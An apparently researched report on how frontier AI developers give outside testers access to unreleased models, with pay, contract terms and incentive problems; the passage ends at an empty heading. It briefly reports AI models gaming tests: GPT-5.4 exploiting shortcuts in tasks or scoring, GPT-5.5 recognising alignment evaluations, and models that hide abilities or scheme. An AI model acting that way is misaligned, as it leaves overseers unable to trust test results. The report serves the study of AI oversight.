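# Outside testing of unreleased AI models as a market for new safety organizations

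## What developers give outside testers, and what they get in return

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as frontier developers. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they often let other organizations test it too. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

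There are few outside testers, or organizations the developer does not own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialized workforce is probably a few hundred people. Among private testers, it names METR, which studies how far models can work on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend; SecureBio, which covers biology; and Irregular, which covers cyberattacks. Governments also run testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

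### From the agreement to the system card

Before a test begins, the developer and the tester agree by contract on what the tester will examine, for how long, and what it may publish. The tester also signs a non-disclosure agreement because it will see an unannounced product. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and confidential, with terms that regulators and the public rarely see.

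The developer then gives the tester access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside tests have used an API, which lets the tester's computers send text to the model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. A tester who wants to know what the model could do if misused also needs a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, because otherwise the tester may mistake a refusal for inability. A tester looking for deception needs the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

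Both parties have secrets to protect, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) detail in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design and the workings of its safeguards. The tester needs to keep its questions private, because if they reach the developer's servers and end up in the next model's training data, that model's score will partly reflect memorized answers. OpenAI says it offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", but Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on test data. Testers also have trouble confirming that the version they examined is the one customers later get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would settle this without revealing anything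 about the model.

Many current tests give the model a task, such as finding a way into a practice network, and let it work on its own through a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Scores from these tests need a lot of checking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability). Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

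Some outside reviewers run no new tests. OpenAI used retraining to make gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public, as dangerous as possible. Few groups outside the large developers could repeat that experiment, so outsiders reviewed its methods and results, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response.

At the end the tester reports its findings to the developer, which can correct errors, fix faults and ask for cuts. OpenAI reviews and approves what its testers publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes an Anthropic scheme in which narrow reviewers such as SecureBio need permission to publish but testers with fuller access do not. A summary usually goes into the system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model, and the tester may also publish a longer account. Brundage and colleagues found that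 some summaries leave out the method and some do not name the tester.

### Access, free model use and cash

A developer can give outside testers access, free model use, or cash for their work, and a tester can have one without the others. Access is permission to use a model, or a particular version of it, before release. Free model use means API credits or tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill use of their models). OpenAI says that it offers all its outside testers compensation, as direct payment, credits or in another form, and that some decline it, though they still get access.

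Free model use can change the findings of tests with long tasks, because a tester that runs out of tokens early may report a model as weaker than it is. For a short questionnaire, it is probably the least important of the three. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the model's performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

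Testers who get access must also protect the developer's confidential information. A three-person start-up would find it hard to match the measures METR (2026) lists for this, which include outside security advisers, automated alerts and security audits at least once a year.

### What the developer gains

Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, gives three reasons for using outside testers: to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. The last is perhaps the clearest, because people who can write a good virology test or a realistic break-in exercise are scarce, and a developer may find it quicker to borrow them than to hire them.

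Outside testing gives developers credibility they lack when they report only their own tests. Brundage and colleagues expect independent review to help developers win over corporate customers, government agencies and insurers. That forecast deserves some caution because Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that would gain from more outside review, but companies that assess only themselves have less credibility in most industries.

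There is better evidence for early warning. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and CAISI that found safety problems that developers addressed before release. OpenAI has also described working with a CAISI team to find and fix security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. But Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, when the developer's own staff might have been using the model for some time. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, a tester who works inside a developer over time with access close to an employee's.

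Legal compliance is the newest benefit for developers. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, agree to have qualified independent outsiders test their models. Illinois's SB 315 calls for a yearly independent audit. The developers' own safety policies commit them to much less. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of external tests "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

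### How much a tester can conclude

Under the Code, signatories should give testers "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, an earlier paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), tries to fill this gap by separating what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how much time the tester has.

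The paper describes access to the model on an established scale. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Developers can also share information about training data, the settings in which the product will run, their internal test results, and their safeguards. The paper combines model access and information into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

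| Level | What the tester gets | What it can conclude | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box use of checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; safety filters on or off; an outline of training topics, internal results and safeguards; at least 20 business days | That the model has certain obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Any firm claim that an ability is absent |
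| AL2 | Also retraining on the tester's own data, control of sampling, log-probabilities and filter responses; detailed accounts of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable upper limit on ability; how well safeguards stand up to targeted attack | Hidden behaviour that shows only in the model's internal states; a check of the developer's results against its full reports |
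| AL3 | Also full view of internal states, with custom retraining; breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Whether the model conceals abilities or underperforms on purpose, with the best odds now available; whether the developer's reported results hold up | Risks that depend on how the company's staff and live systems handle the model |

The gain from AL1 to AL2 is partly in statistical precision. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right 30 percent of the time, a tester who can only ask it 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046). A tester with log-probabilities can read the 30 percent off directly. Retraining the model on a small set of extra examples can also bring out an ability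 that ordinary prompting missed. At AL3 the tester can look at activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe methods for finding harmful abilities in activations even when no output has shown them. They also concede that the same model can behave very differently from one product to another, which limits what anyone can conclude from testing the model alone.

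Even within AL1, access to a model's reasoning can change how a tester interprets a result. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, it indicated to the model that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. OpenAI's playbook reports that Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and that in 52 percent of those runs it found moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognized a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison runs. A tester who saw only the answers would have had the reassuring result without the signs of evaluation awareness.

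Practice has often fallen short of this scheme. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too short to meet AL1. They treat AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires, but admit that the Code is open to interpretation. They also found no case, as of January 2026, of an outside tester trying white-box access on a closed model. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since log-probabilities cut the number of runs a tester needs, but someone still has to design the tests, and a week is short for that. Long windows also have a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while the tester works on an old version.

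### A market with few buyers

In a hypothetical example, a testing organization earns $4 million a year from four developers: $2 million from A, $1 million from B, $600,000 from C and $400,000 from D. It has 16 staff, who cost $250,000 each. If A leaves, the organization loses half its income, which is the pay of eight people. To make up the loss, it would have to double its sales to the other three. An accountancy firm could look for new clients among thousands of companies, but a testing organization has only a few frontier developers to approach.

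A fifth developer, E, might pay the tester nothing but give it $300,000 worth of tokens a year and early access to its models, including their chain of thought. If E cancelled the tokens, the tester could buy its own for 7.5 percent of its income. If E withdrew access, the tester would lose no revenue, but its staff would have to stop testing E's unreleased models, because it could not buy that access from anyone else. If E was the only developer that shared its chain of thought, the tester's work on deception in reasoning text would stop too.

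Public funding does not guarantee testers access to models. AISI has a government budget of £66 million a year, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that it did not get early access to a new model.

Developers have leverage over testers that ordinary customers lack. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. As a cautionary example, they cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron for $25 million and also sold it $27 million of consulting. Establishing whether anything similar has happened in AI testing would require evidence from particular cases. Developers also depend on testers to some extent, because qualified testers are scarce and can choose their engagements. Brundage and colleagues say that testers choose partly by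 what they expect to learn, for instance from a kind of access that nobody has had before.

A test that catches a dangerous ability in time protects people who will never use the product, but a developer has little reason to consider them when deciding how much testing to buy. The developer also knows that a rival may skip the expense. Left to themselves, developers would therefore probably buy less testing than the public would want. Philanthropy covers part of the difference. According to Brundage and colleagues, testers as a group rely on a mixture of grants and company payments.

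That mixture makes the developers' influence hard to judge, so it helps to ask separately whether access or revenue affected each organization's founding and whether either affected what it studied. A group could owe its existence to a charitable grant and its research programme to the one developer that showed it a chain of thought. The useful evidence about the founding is the order of events, especially whether the first grant came before the first contract. Influence on the research programme is harder to trace, and requires comparing what the founders meant to study with what they worked on after a developer gave them access.

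## OpenAI's payments and contract terms for outside testers

Contracts between developers and outside testers are usually secret, but in November 2025 OpenAI described how it pays testers and published excerpts from its agreements with them. By then it had been bringing in outside testers for several years, often as individuals.

In 2023 OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts who try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix problems before release. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of GPT-4o over several months. OpenAI recruited them for their individual expertise, which probably gave few of them a reason to found an organization.

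In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, but did not mention pay. Applicants could propose new tests or build controlled demonstrations of serious harm that a model might cause. The call, *Early access for safety testing*, lists three existing studies as examples of what OpenAI wanted. One compares AI agents with human experts at AI research, one tests for scheming, and one measures how harmful AI agents can be. METR and Apollo specialise in the first two subjects, so OpenAI was asking other researchers for more of what those groups already did. This suggests that testers had some influence over what OpenAI wanted. However, both groups had already tested its o1 model, and OpenAI may have encouraged their choice of subject before then.

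OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The testers included METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and the UK and US governments' testing institutes.

### What OpenAI asks testers to do

OpenAI's statement of 19 November 2025 describes three kinds of outside assessment: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

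In an independent evaluation, a testing organization uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a particular ability or risk. Outside organizations tested GPT-5's ability to complete long tasks without human help, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. They also tested for scheming, deception and attempts to escape oversight. The tests included METR's time-horizon measurement and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Biology and cyber testers used the model with and without its safeguards, and several other organizations could read its chain of thought. OpenAI also shared some of its own results to show testers where the model had improved. This probably saved them time, but it may have steered them towards abilities OpenAI had already noticed.

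Outside reviewers of gpt-oss assessed OpenAI's methodology. OpenAI had retrained the model to find out whether a malicious user could raise it to "High" capability in biology or cyber, a level at which OpenAI's rules require safeguards before release. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers records of test runs and details of the retraining, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR also released a summary of its own advice, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

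Readers can therefore compare a reviewer's account with the developer's, which is rarely possible for outside tests. The reviewers still depended on experiments that OpenAI had designed and run. They could point out that a step looked too weak but could not test a stronger version themselves.

OpenAI recruits individual specialists for expert probing. Before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel tested a helpful-only model on biological scenarios the panelists had devised themselves. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave usable step-by-step guidance and where it only summarized. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to success. Experts can notice problems that a fixed questionnaire would miss, but their scores were estimates of how novices would do, which is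 weaker evidence than watching novices try.

Independent evaluations are the most likely of these to support a lasting organization, because they need private tests, software to run them and staff who can repeat the work for each new model. An expert panel, by contrast, can disband once its members have returned their surveys.

OpenAI offers cash or subsidized model use for all of this work. The company says that testers need stable funding and that payment never depends on a test's results. METR is among the testers that decline payment on principle. The offer probably makes it less risky to start a testing organization, since a founder can expect some income once OpenAI agrees to a project. But OpenAI chooses which projects to accept. Its statement does not include payment amounts or the names of testers who take cash, so an outsider cannot work out from it how much any tester depends on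 OpenAI.

### What testers may publish

The published contract excerpts are illustrative, and OpenAI left out some of the surrounding text. Two excerpts call the tester a "Supplier". Another refers to a "Researcher" and seems to come from a different kind of agreement.

Under the supplier terms, a tester may use its work for research, academic publication or education if it meets three conditions:

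- The use is not commercial.
- The tester does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.
- The tester submits the work to OpenAI and gets written approval before any publication.

The tester either keeps this right or gets it back from OpenAI under a licence, which implies that OpenAI owns the work in some agreements. The ban on commercial use probably matters little to a charity, but a company would need further permission to sell a report or product based on what it had made for OpenAI.

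Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the tester created or discovered by using them. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date when the tester proposes to publish, so a model that was secret during the test may be public by the time the report is ready. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", and testers often work with versions that OpenAI never releases. A helpful-only model or an early checkpoint may therefore stay confidential indefinitely.

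Another clause makes the agreement's terms and all of the tester's work product confidential. It exempts information that is public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that the tester rightfully received from someone else. Because the terms are secret, a tester normally cannot tell its readers what the contract kept it from reporting. The excerpts OpenAI has published are presumably exempt now that they are public.

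The researcher terms are more generous. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, and does not cover information the researcher developed independently. Researchers may publish non-commercial results from the generally available version without asking first, but they need written approval to publish results from other versions. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, after making reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure.

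Suppose a tester examines a helpful-only version of a model in June and OpenAI releases the finished model in August. A tester on researcher terms could repeat its tests on the public model in September and publish the new results freely, but would need approval to publish the June results within the two years. A tester on supplier terms would need approval to publish the June results and any later work it did under the contract. The June results might well be the important ones, because they would show what the model could do when it did not refuse.

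OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clauses do not limit its review to those grounds or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond. OpenAI has approved detailed reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, but outsiders cannot tell how often it asked for cuts, because the drafts are confidential.

### Why a fixed fee may not be enough

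Brundage and colleagues argue that paying a tester the same fee whatever it finds is necessary but insufficient, because the tester may believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. That belief would give it a reason to soften its report.

As a hypothetical example, a tester might charge $300,000 per model and hope to test the next four. If it thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90 percent to 70 percent, the report has an expected cost of $240,000 (0.2 × 4 × $300,000), even though the fee for the current test is safe. This can influence the tester without any threat from the developer, as long as the tester believes the numbers. A tester that refuses payment can make a similar calculation about access to future models.

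OpenAI's statement partly answers the objection. The company's fees do not depend on results, its independent evaluators use their own methods, and it says it supports a diverse group of testers. It also has a reasonable case that testers need money to do good work, and developers are an obvious source of it. But the statement does not explain how OpenAI decides which testers to invite back, and a tester hoping for repeat business would worry about that decision. OpenAI recommends "sustained relationships" with testers. These let testers learn how the company's systems work and avoid arranging access from scratch each time, but they also give testers more to lose if they are not invited back.

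But testers also have a reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work, so a tester known for lenient reports would have little to sell. This deters lenient reports only if outsiders can recognize them, which they often cannot do when the evidence comes from a version of the model that nobody else may use.

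### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

Brundage and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence on other ways of paying auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides some of the best evidence, from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and sent their findings to the regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost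 of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, and changed the rules for one of them.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average, among plants that reported a payment | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
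| Back-checks | A sample late in the second year, for research only | A random 20 percent of readings, throughout |

For a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors in the reformed system knew that one in five readings would be checked, but not which ones.

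Under the existing system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely in this way, a reduction of about 80 percent. The plants they inspected then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

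Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so it was not simply due to more honest firms working in the reformed system.

This supports the concern about AI testers, but the experiment cannot show how large the problem is under OpenAI's terms. Plants in the existing system could make payment depend on the audit's results, which OpenAI rules out. The experiment compared a worse arrangement than OpenAI's with a much stricter one, and some of the false reporting might have disappeared if Gujarat had banned payment by result and changed nothing else. It also introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks together, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. They have non-experimental evidence that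 the accuracy bonus in the second year helped by itself, but they expect the parts to work best together. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Pollution readings are easier to check than AI test results, because a second AI tester may reach a different answer by using other software or a larger budget, even if the first tester was unbiased. The second tester could still rerun the first tester's tests on the same checkpoint, if the developer kept it available. AI testers also often publish their methods, which makes an invented result harder to hide than a false pollution reading. False reporting on the scale seen in Gujarat therefore seems unlikely. Testers may be more tempted to summarize a worrying result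 mildly than to falsify it, and the experiment did not measure mild summaries.

The biggest difference is probably that an AI developer could refuse a tester access to its next model even if someone else paid the tester's fee, whereas a Gujarat plant in the reformed system could not dismiss its auditor.

### Standards and other ways to pay

AEF-1, a proposed standard, lets developers pay testers but sets conditions on the work. The AI Evaluator Forum produced it. Eight organizations founded the forum in December 2025: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the founders as evaluators "working in the public interest". METR, whose staff contributed to AEF-1, describes it as a standard for independence, access and transparency.

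According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on results and requires testers to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Testers should also be free to choose their own measures and criteria for success instead of only checking the developer's chosen approach. The forum recommends using the standard when drafting contracts. Brundage and colleagues hope that common terms will give testers a consistent minimum of access and stop developers from shopping around for a lenient tester.

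OpenAI's stated policy already meets the condition on payment. Its supplier terms could make disclosure harder, because a tester with a confidential contract may need OpenAI's permission to reveal what it earns from the company.

Disclosure also doesn't make a tester less financially dependent on a developer. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms not to rely on any single client for a material share of their revenue, and other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. A tester with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent. That would be hard with so few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Testers could add other clients or other kinds of work, although consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

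Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a system closer to the Gujarat reform, in which developers would pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Two contributions of $50 million would exceed AISI's annual budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Testers would have to meet minimum qualifications and would have a protected way to report interference.

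Koivula and Tlaie also want testers to rotate between companies after a set period. The Gujarat results give some reason to doubt that rotation would be enough by itself, since auditors there filed so many false reports even with a three-year limit in force. Koivula and Tlaie also call for sufficient access and for sanctions against developers that retaliate, but a fund that relies on voluntary contributions would have little power to enforce either. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would give the developers' own industry body a part in setting up the scheme.

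Other possible payers include regulators, insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call for research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but do not yet recommend a particular payment model.

Their paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who launched AVERI in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he says he learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms for outside testing on their own. AVERI is mainly a think tank, but it plans some pilot audits.

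The paper argues for audits of whole companies, including how they protect their models and make safety decisions, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit. To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes public registers of their financial interests, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. It also proposes a body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for accountancy firms after Enron collapsed. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

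AVERI's finances are some evidence on whether developers' money creates new safety organizations. Its funders include charitable organizations, individual donors, and some current and former employees of frontier developers, and no single donor provides most of its money. It also takes money from the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit if insurers started requiring audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it API credits. AVERI seems to exist partly because of Brundage's experience inside OpenAI, and not because of revenue from developers.

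### OpenAI's guidance in 2026

OpenAI published a new playbook for testers on 29 May 2026, mostly about methods. The company asks testers who measure a model's abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, so that their setup is no weaker than what customers use. It also advises testers on getting the best performance from a model, and shares the model's reasoning text where they need it to look for deception. METR and Apollo have used this kind of access to reasoning text since GPT-5.

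The request to use Codex slightly limits testers' choice of methods. But it should make them less likely to underestimate a dangerous ability, so it doesn't look like pressure for reassuring results. The playbook does not cover payment or OpenAI's right to approve publications.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says outside assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. Under AEF-1, they would also disclose the tester's financial ties to the developer.

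The EU may set some of these conditions. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

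## Anthropic's funding call and Google DeepMind's choice of testers

OpenAI mostly recruited outsiders to test particular models, but in July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to write new tests. Its funding call, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, invited organizations to propose evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a way to score a model's answers.

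A nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had already evaluated Anthropic's systems, according to the company's *Red teaming and model evaluations*. In March 2024 Anthropic argued in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* that the whole industry needed effective third-party testing. By July it thought demand for good evaluations was growing faster than supply.

### From safety policy to shopping list

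Anthropic asked for evaluations tied to its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), broader measures of ability and safety, and tools that make evaluations easier to build. It called all three its highest priorities without ranking them, though it listed the ASL work first and described it in the most detail.

The ASLs come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the company to add safety and security measures as its models become more capable. The September 2023 version, still in force in July 2024, put a model at ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had low-level autonomous abilities. It described ASL-4 only in outline. Anthropic therefore needed tests to show when a model had reached these levels. Most of the ASL areas in the call correspond to one part of the ASL-3 definition.

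| Area in the call | What Anthropic wanted to measure | Closest part of ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding weaknesses, exploiting them and moving through a network, at the level of sophisticated attackers | Catastrophic misuse |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | How much a model helps novices or experts create such threats, and whether it can design worse ones | Catastrophic misuse |
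| Autonomy | AI research at junior to expert level; acquiring money and computing power; copying out model weights | Autonomous abilities |
| Other national security risks | For applicants to propose, with a detailed account of the threat | Catastrophic misuse |
| Social manipulation | How much a model adds to existing disinformation and manipulation | Misuse, but a loose fit |
| Misalignment | Deception that gets past an organization's security or sabotages it | Autonomous abilities, but a loose fit |

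The cyber entry shows how Anthropic turned a policy into a research request. "Catastrophic misuse" is too vague to test, so Anthropic narrowed it to the abilities that a serious attacker needs. It then suggested testing these with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Existing challenges were often too easy or had solutions online, so Anthropic wanted new ones without public solutions. An applicant could start work from that description without knowing much about the policy.

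The policy explains only part of the list, however. Anthropic justified the misalignment entry with its own research, which had found that models can learn dangerous goals and keep them through safety training. It also asked for tens of thousands of difficult science questions and for tests in more languages, which would be useful for improving and selling models as well as for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) presented the whole programme as an attempt to prove that Anthropic's models were the best.

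The call left out interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), training methods that make models safer, protection of model weights from theft, and the welfare of AI systems. It also did not cover reviews of Anthropic's own decisions, such as where to set its ASL thresholds. These omissions are unsurprising in a call for evaluations, but a founder who relied on it for ideas would probably have started a group that measures models rather than one that tries to fix them.

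### What Anthropic considered a good evaluation

Anthropic listed ten qualities and working habits it wanted in evaluations. They were to be hard enough to measure ASL-3 or ASL-4 abilities or expert-level behaviour, absent from the model's training data, and easy to run automatically. Anthropic wanted subject experts to write or review the questions where relevant, and human experts to take the test for comparison. It asked for formats other than multiple choice and for documentation that would let others repeat the work.

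Some of these qualities conflict. Anthropic preferred 1,000 or even 10,000 tasks to 100, but expert questions are expensive. *Gemini 2.5*, a 2025 technical report from Google, reports that experts earned up to $5,000 for each question accepted into the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. At that rate, 1,000 questions would cost $5 million. Most questions would cost far less, and Anthropic said it also valued small, high-quality sets, but a new group would still struggle to provide both volume and expertise.

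The hardest requirement was probably realism, meaning that a high score should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that when models scored highly on earlier tests, experts usually decided that the test was not enough to worry them. A group whose test seemed to meet the requirement might therefore have to build a harder version a few months later.

Anthropic advised applicants to write one to five tasks, run a model on them and read the transcripts before writing more. It recommended using either METR's standard for building tasks or the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, and pointed applicants interested in autonomy to METR's public tasks. Existing testers had thus influenced Anthropic's idea of a good evaluation before it offered to fund new ones.

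### Funding, selection and results

Anthropic promised "a range of funding options" suited to each project's needs and stage, but gave no amounts. Its staff would review proposals as they arrived and contact the applicants they selected. Those applicants could then refine their tests with Anthropic's specialists, including its Frontier Red Team. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had hired a full-time coordinator and might invest in promising projects or buy them. A founder could see a sale as a reward, but a group that Anthropic bought would no longer be an outside tester.

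The terms did not include early access to models, so a recipient could write a test and hand it over without ever examining an unreleased model. Ownership of the tests was also uncertain, and according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*, it was unclear how Anthropic would share the evaluations with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic's announcement opened applications, so it names no recipients and describes no finished work. It shows what Anthropic was willing to fund in July 2024, but not whether the money founded or redirected any organization. Showing that the call created a group would require evidence that the group received money and that its founders decided to start it after reading the call. Showing that the call redirected an existing group would also require the group's research plans from before the grant. Tests of cyber or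 biological abilities that appeared after July 2024 are not enough evidence, because the people who wrote them may have had other reasons.

Charitable money is one such reason. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, later published its own request for ability tests. It complained, much as Anthropic had, that models had already reached the top of some benchmarks and that others were too easy to be relevant to a catastrophe. It also wanted tests on which strong performance would be real evidence of danger, which is close to Anthropic's demand for realism. A researcher who set up a group in 2025 to write such tests could have been responding to either funder, or to neither.

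### How Google DeepMind tests with outsiders

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chooses its testers privately. Its External Safety Testing Program pays a small number of groups to examine its most capable Gemini models.

Google gave these groups black-box access to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks through AI Studio, its platform for programmers. Like other AI Studio users, they could turn off the safety filters. Each group devised its own methods within a subject that Google assigned. Some worked full-time and others part-time. Google paid them for their time but did not disclose the rates.

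Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports, from Google's answers to a survey, that the company's longest test lasted between three and five weeks, compared with two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5. It is therefore unclear whether Google met the minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, that Charnock and colleagues propose. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave at least some testers a helpful-only model, but Google gave its testers the ordinary model with its filters off. Even without filters, a model may refuse because of its training, so Google's testers probably found it harder to tell refusal from inability than OpenAI's testers did, though they had more time.

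Google also told the institute that it did not log or keep the testers' inputs or the model's outputs. But testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro handed over their prompts and the model's responses with their findings, so Google saw at least some of their questions. Google's own experts then rated how severe the outputs were and judged whether the model had reached a Critical Capability Level, the company's equivalent of an ASL threshold. The institute's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI list a right for testers to publish, usually after the company has reviewed the text, but its entry for Google lists no such right.

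The outside groups did not test the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when the report came out they had not tested any of Google's smaller Flash models. With Gemini 3 Pro, they again tested an earlier version. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company's internal tests found no material change in ability between that version and the final one. That may well be right, but readers have no evidence for it beyond Google's own statement.

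### Which testers Google names

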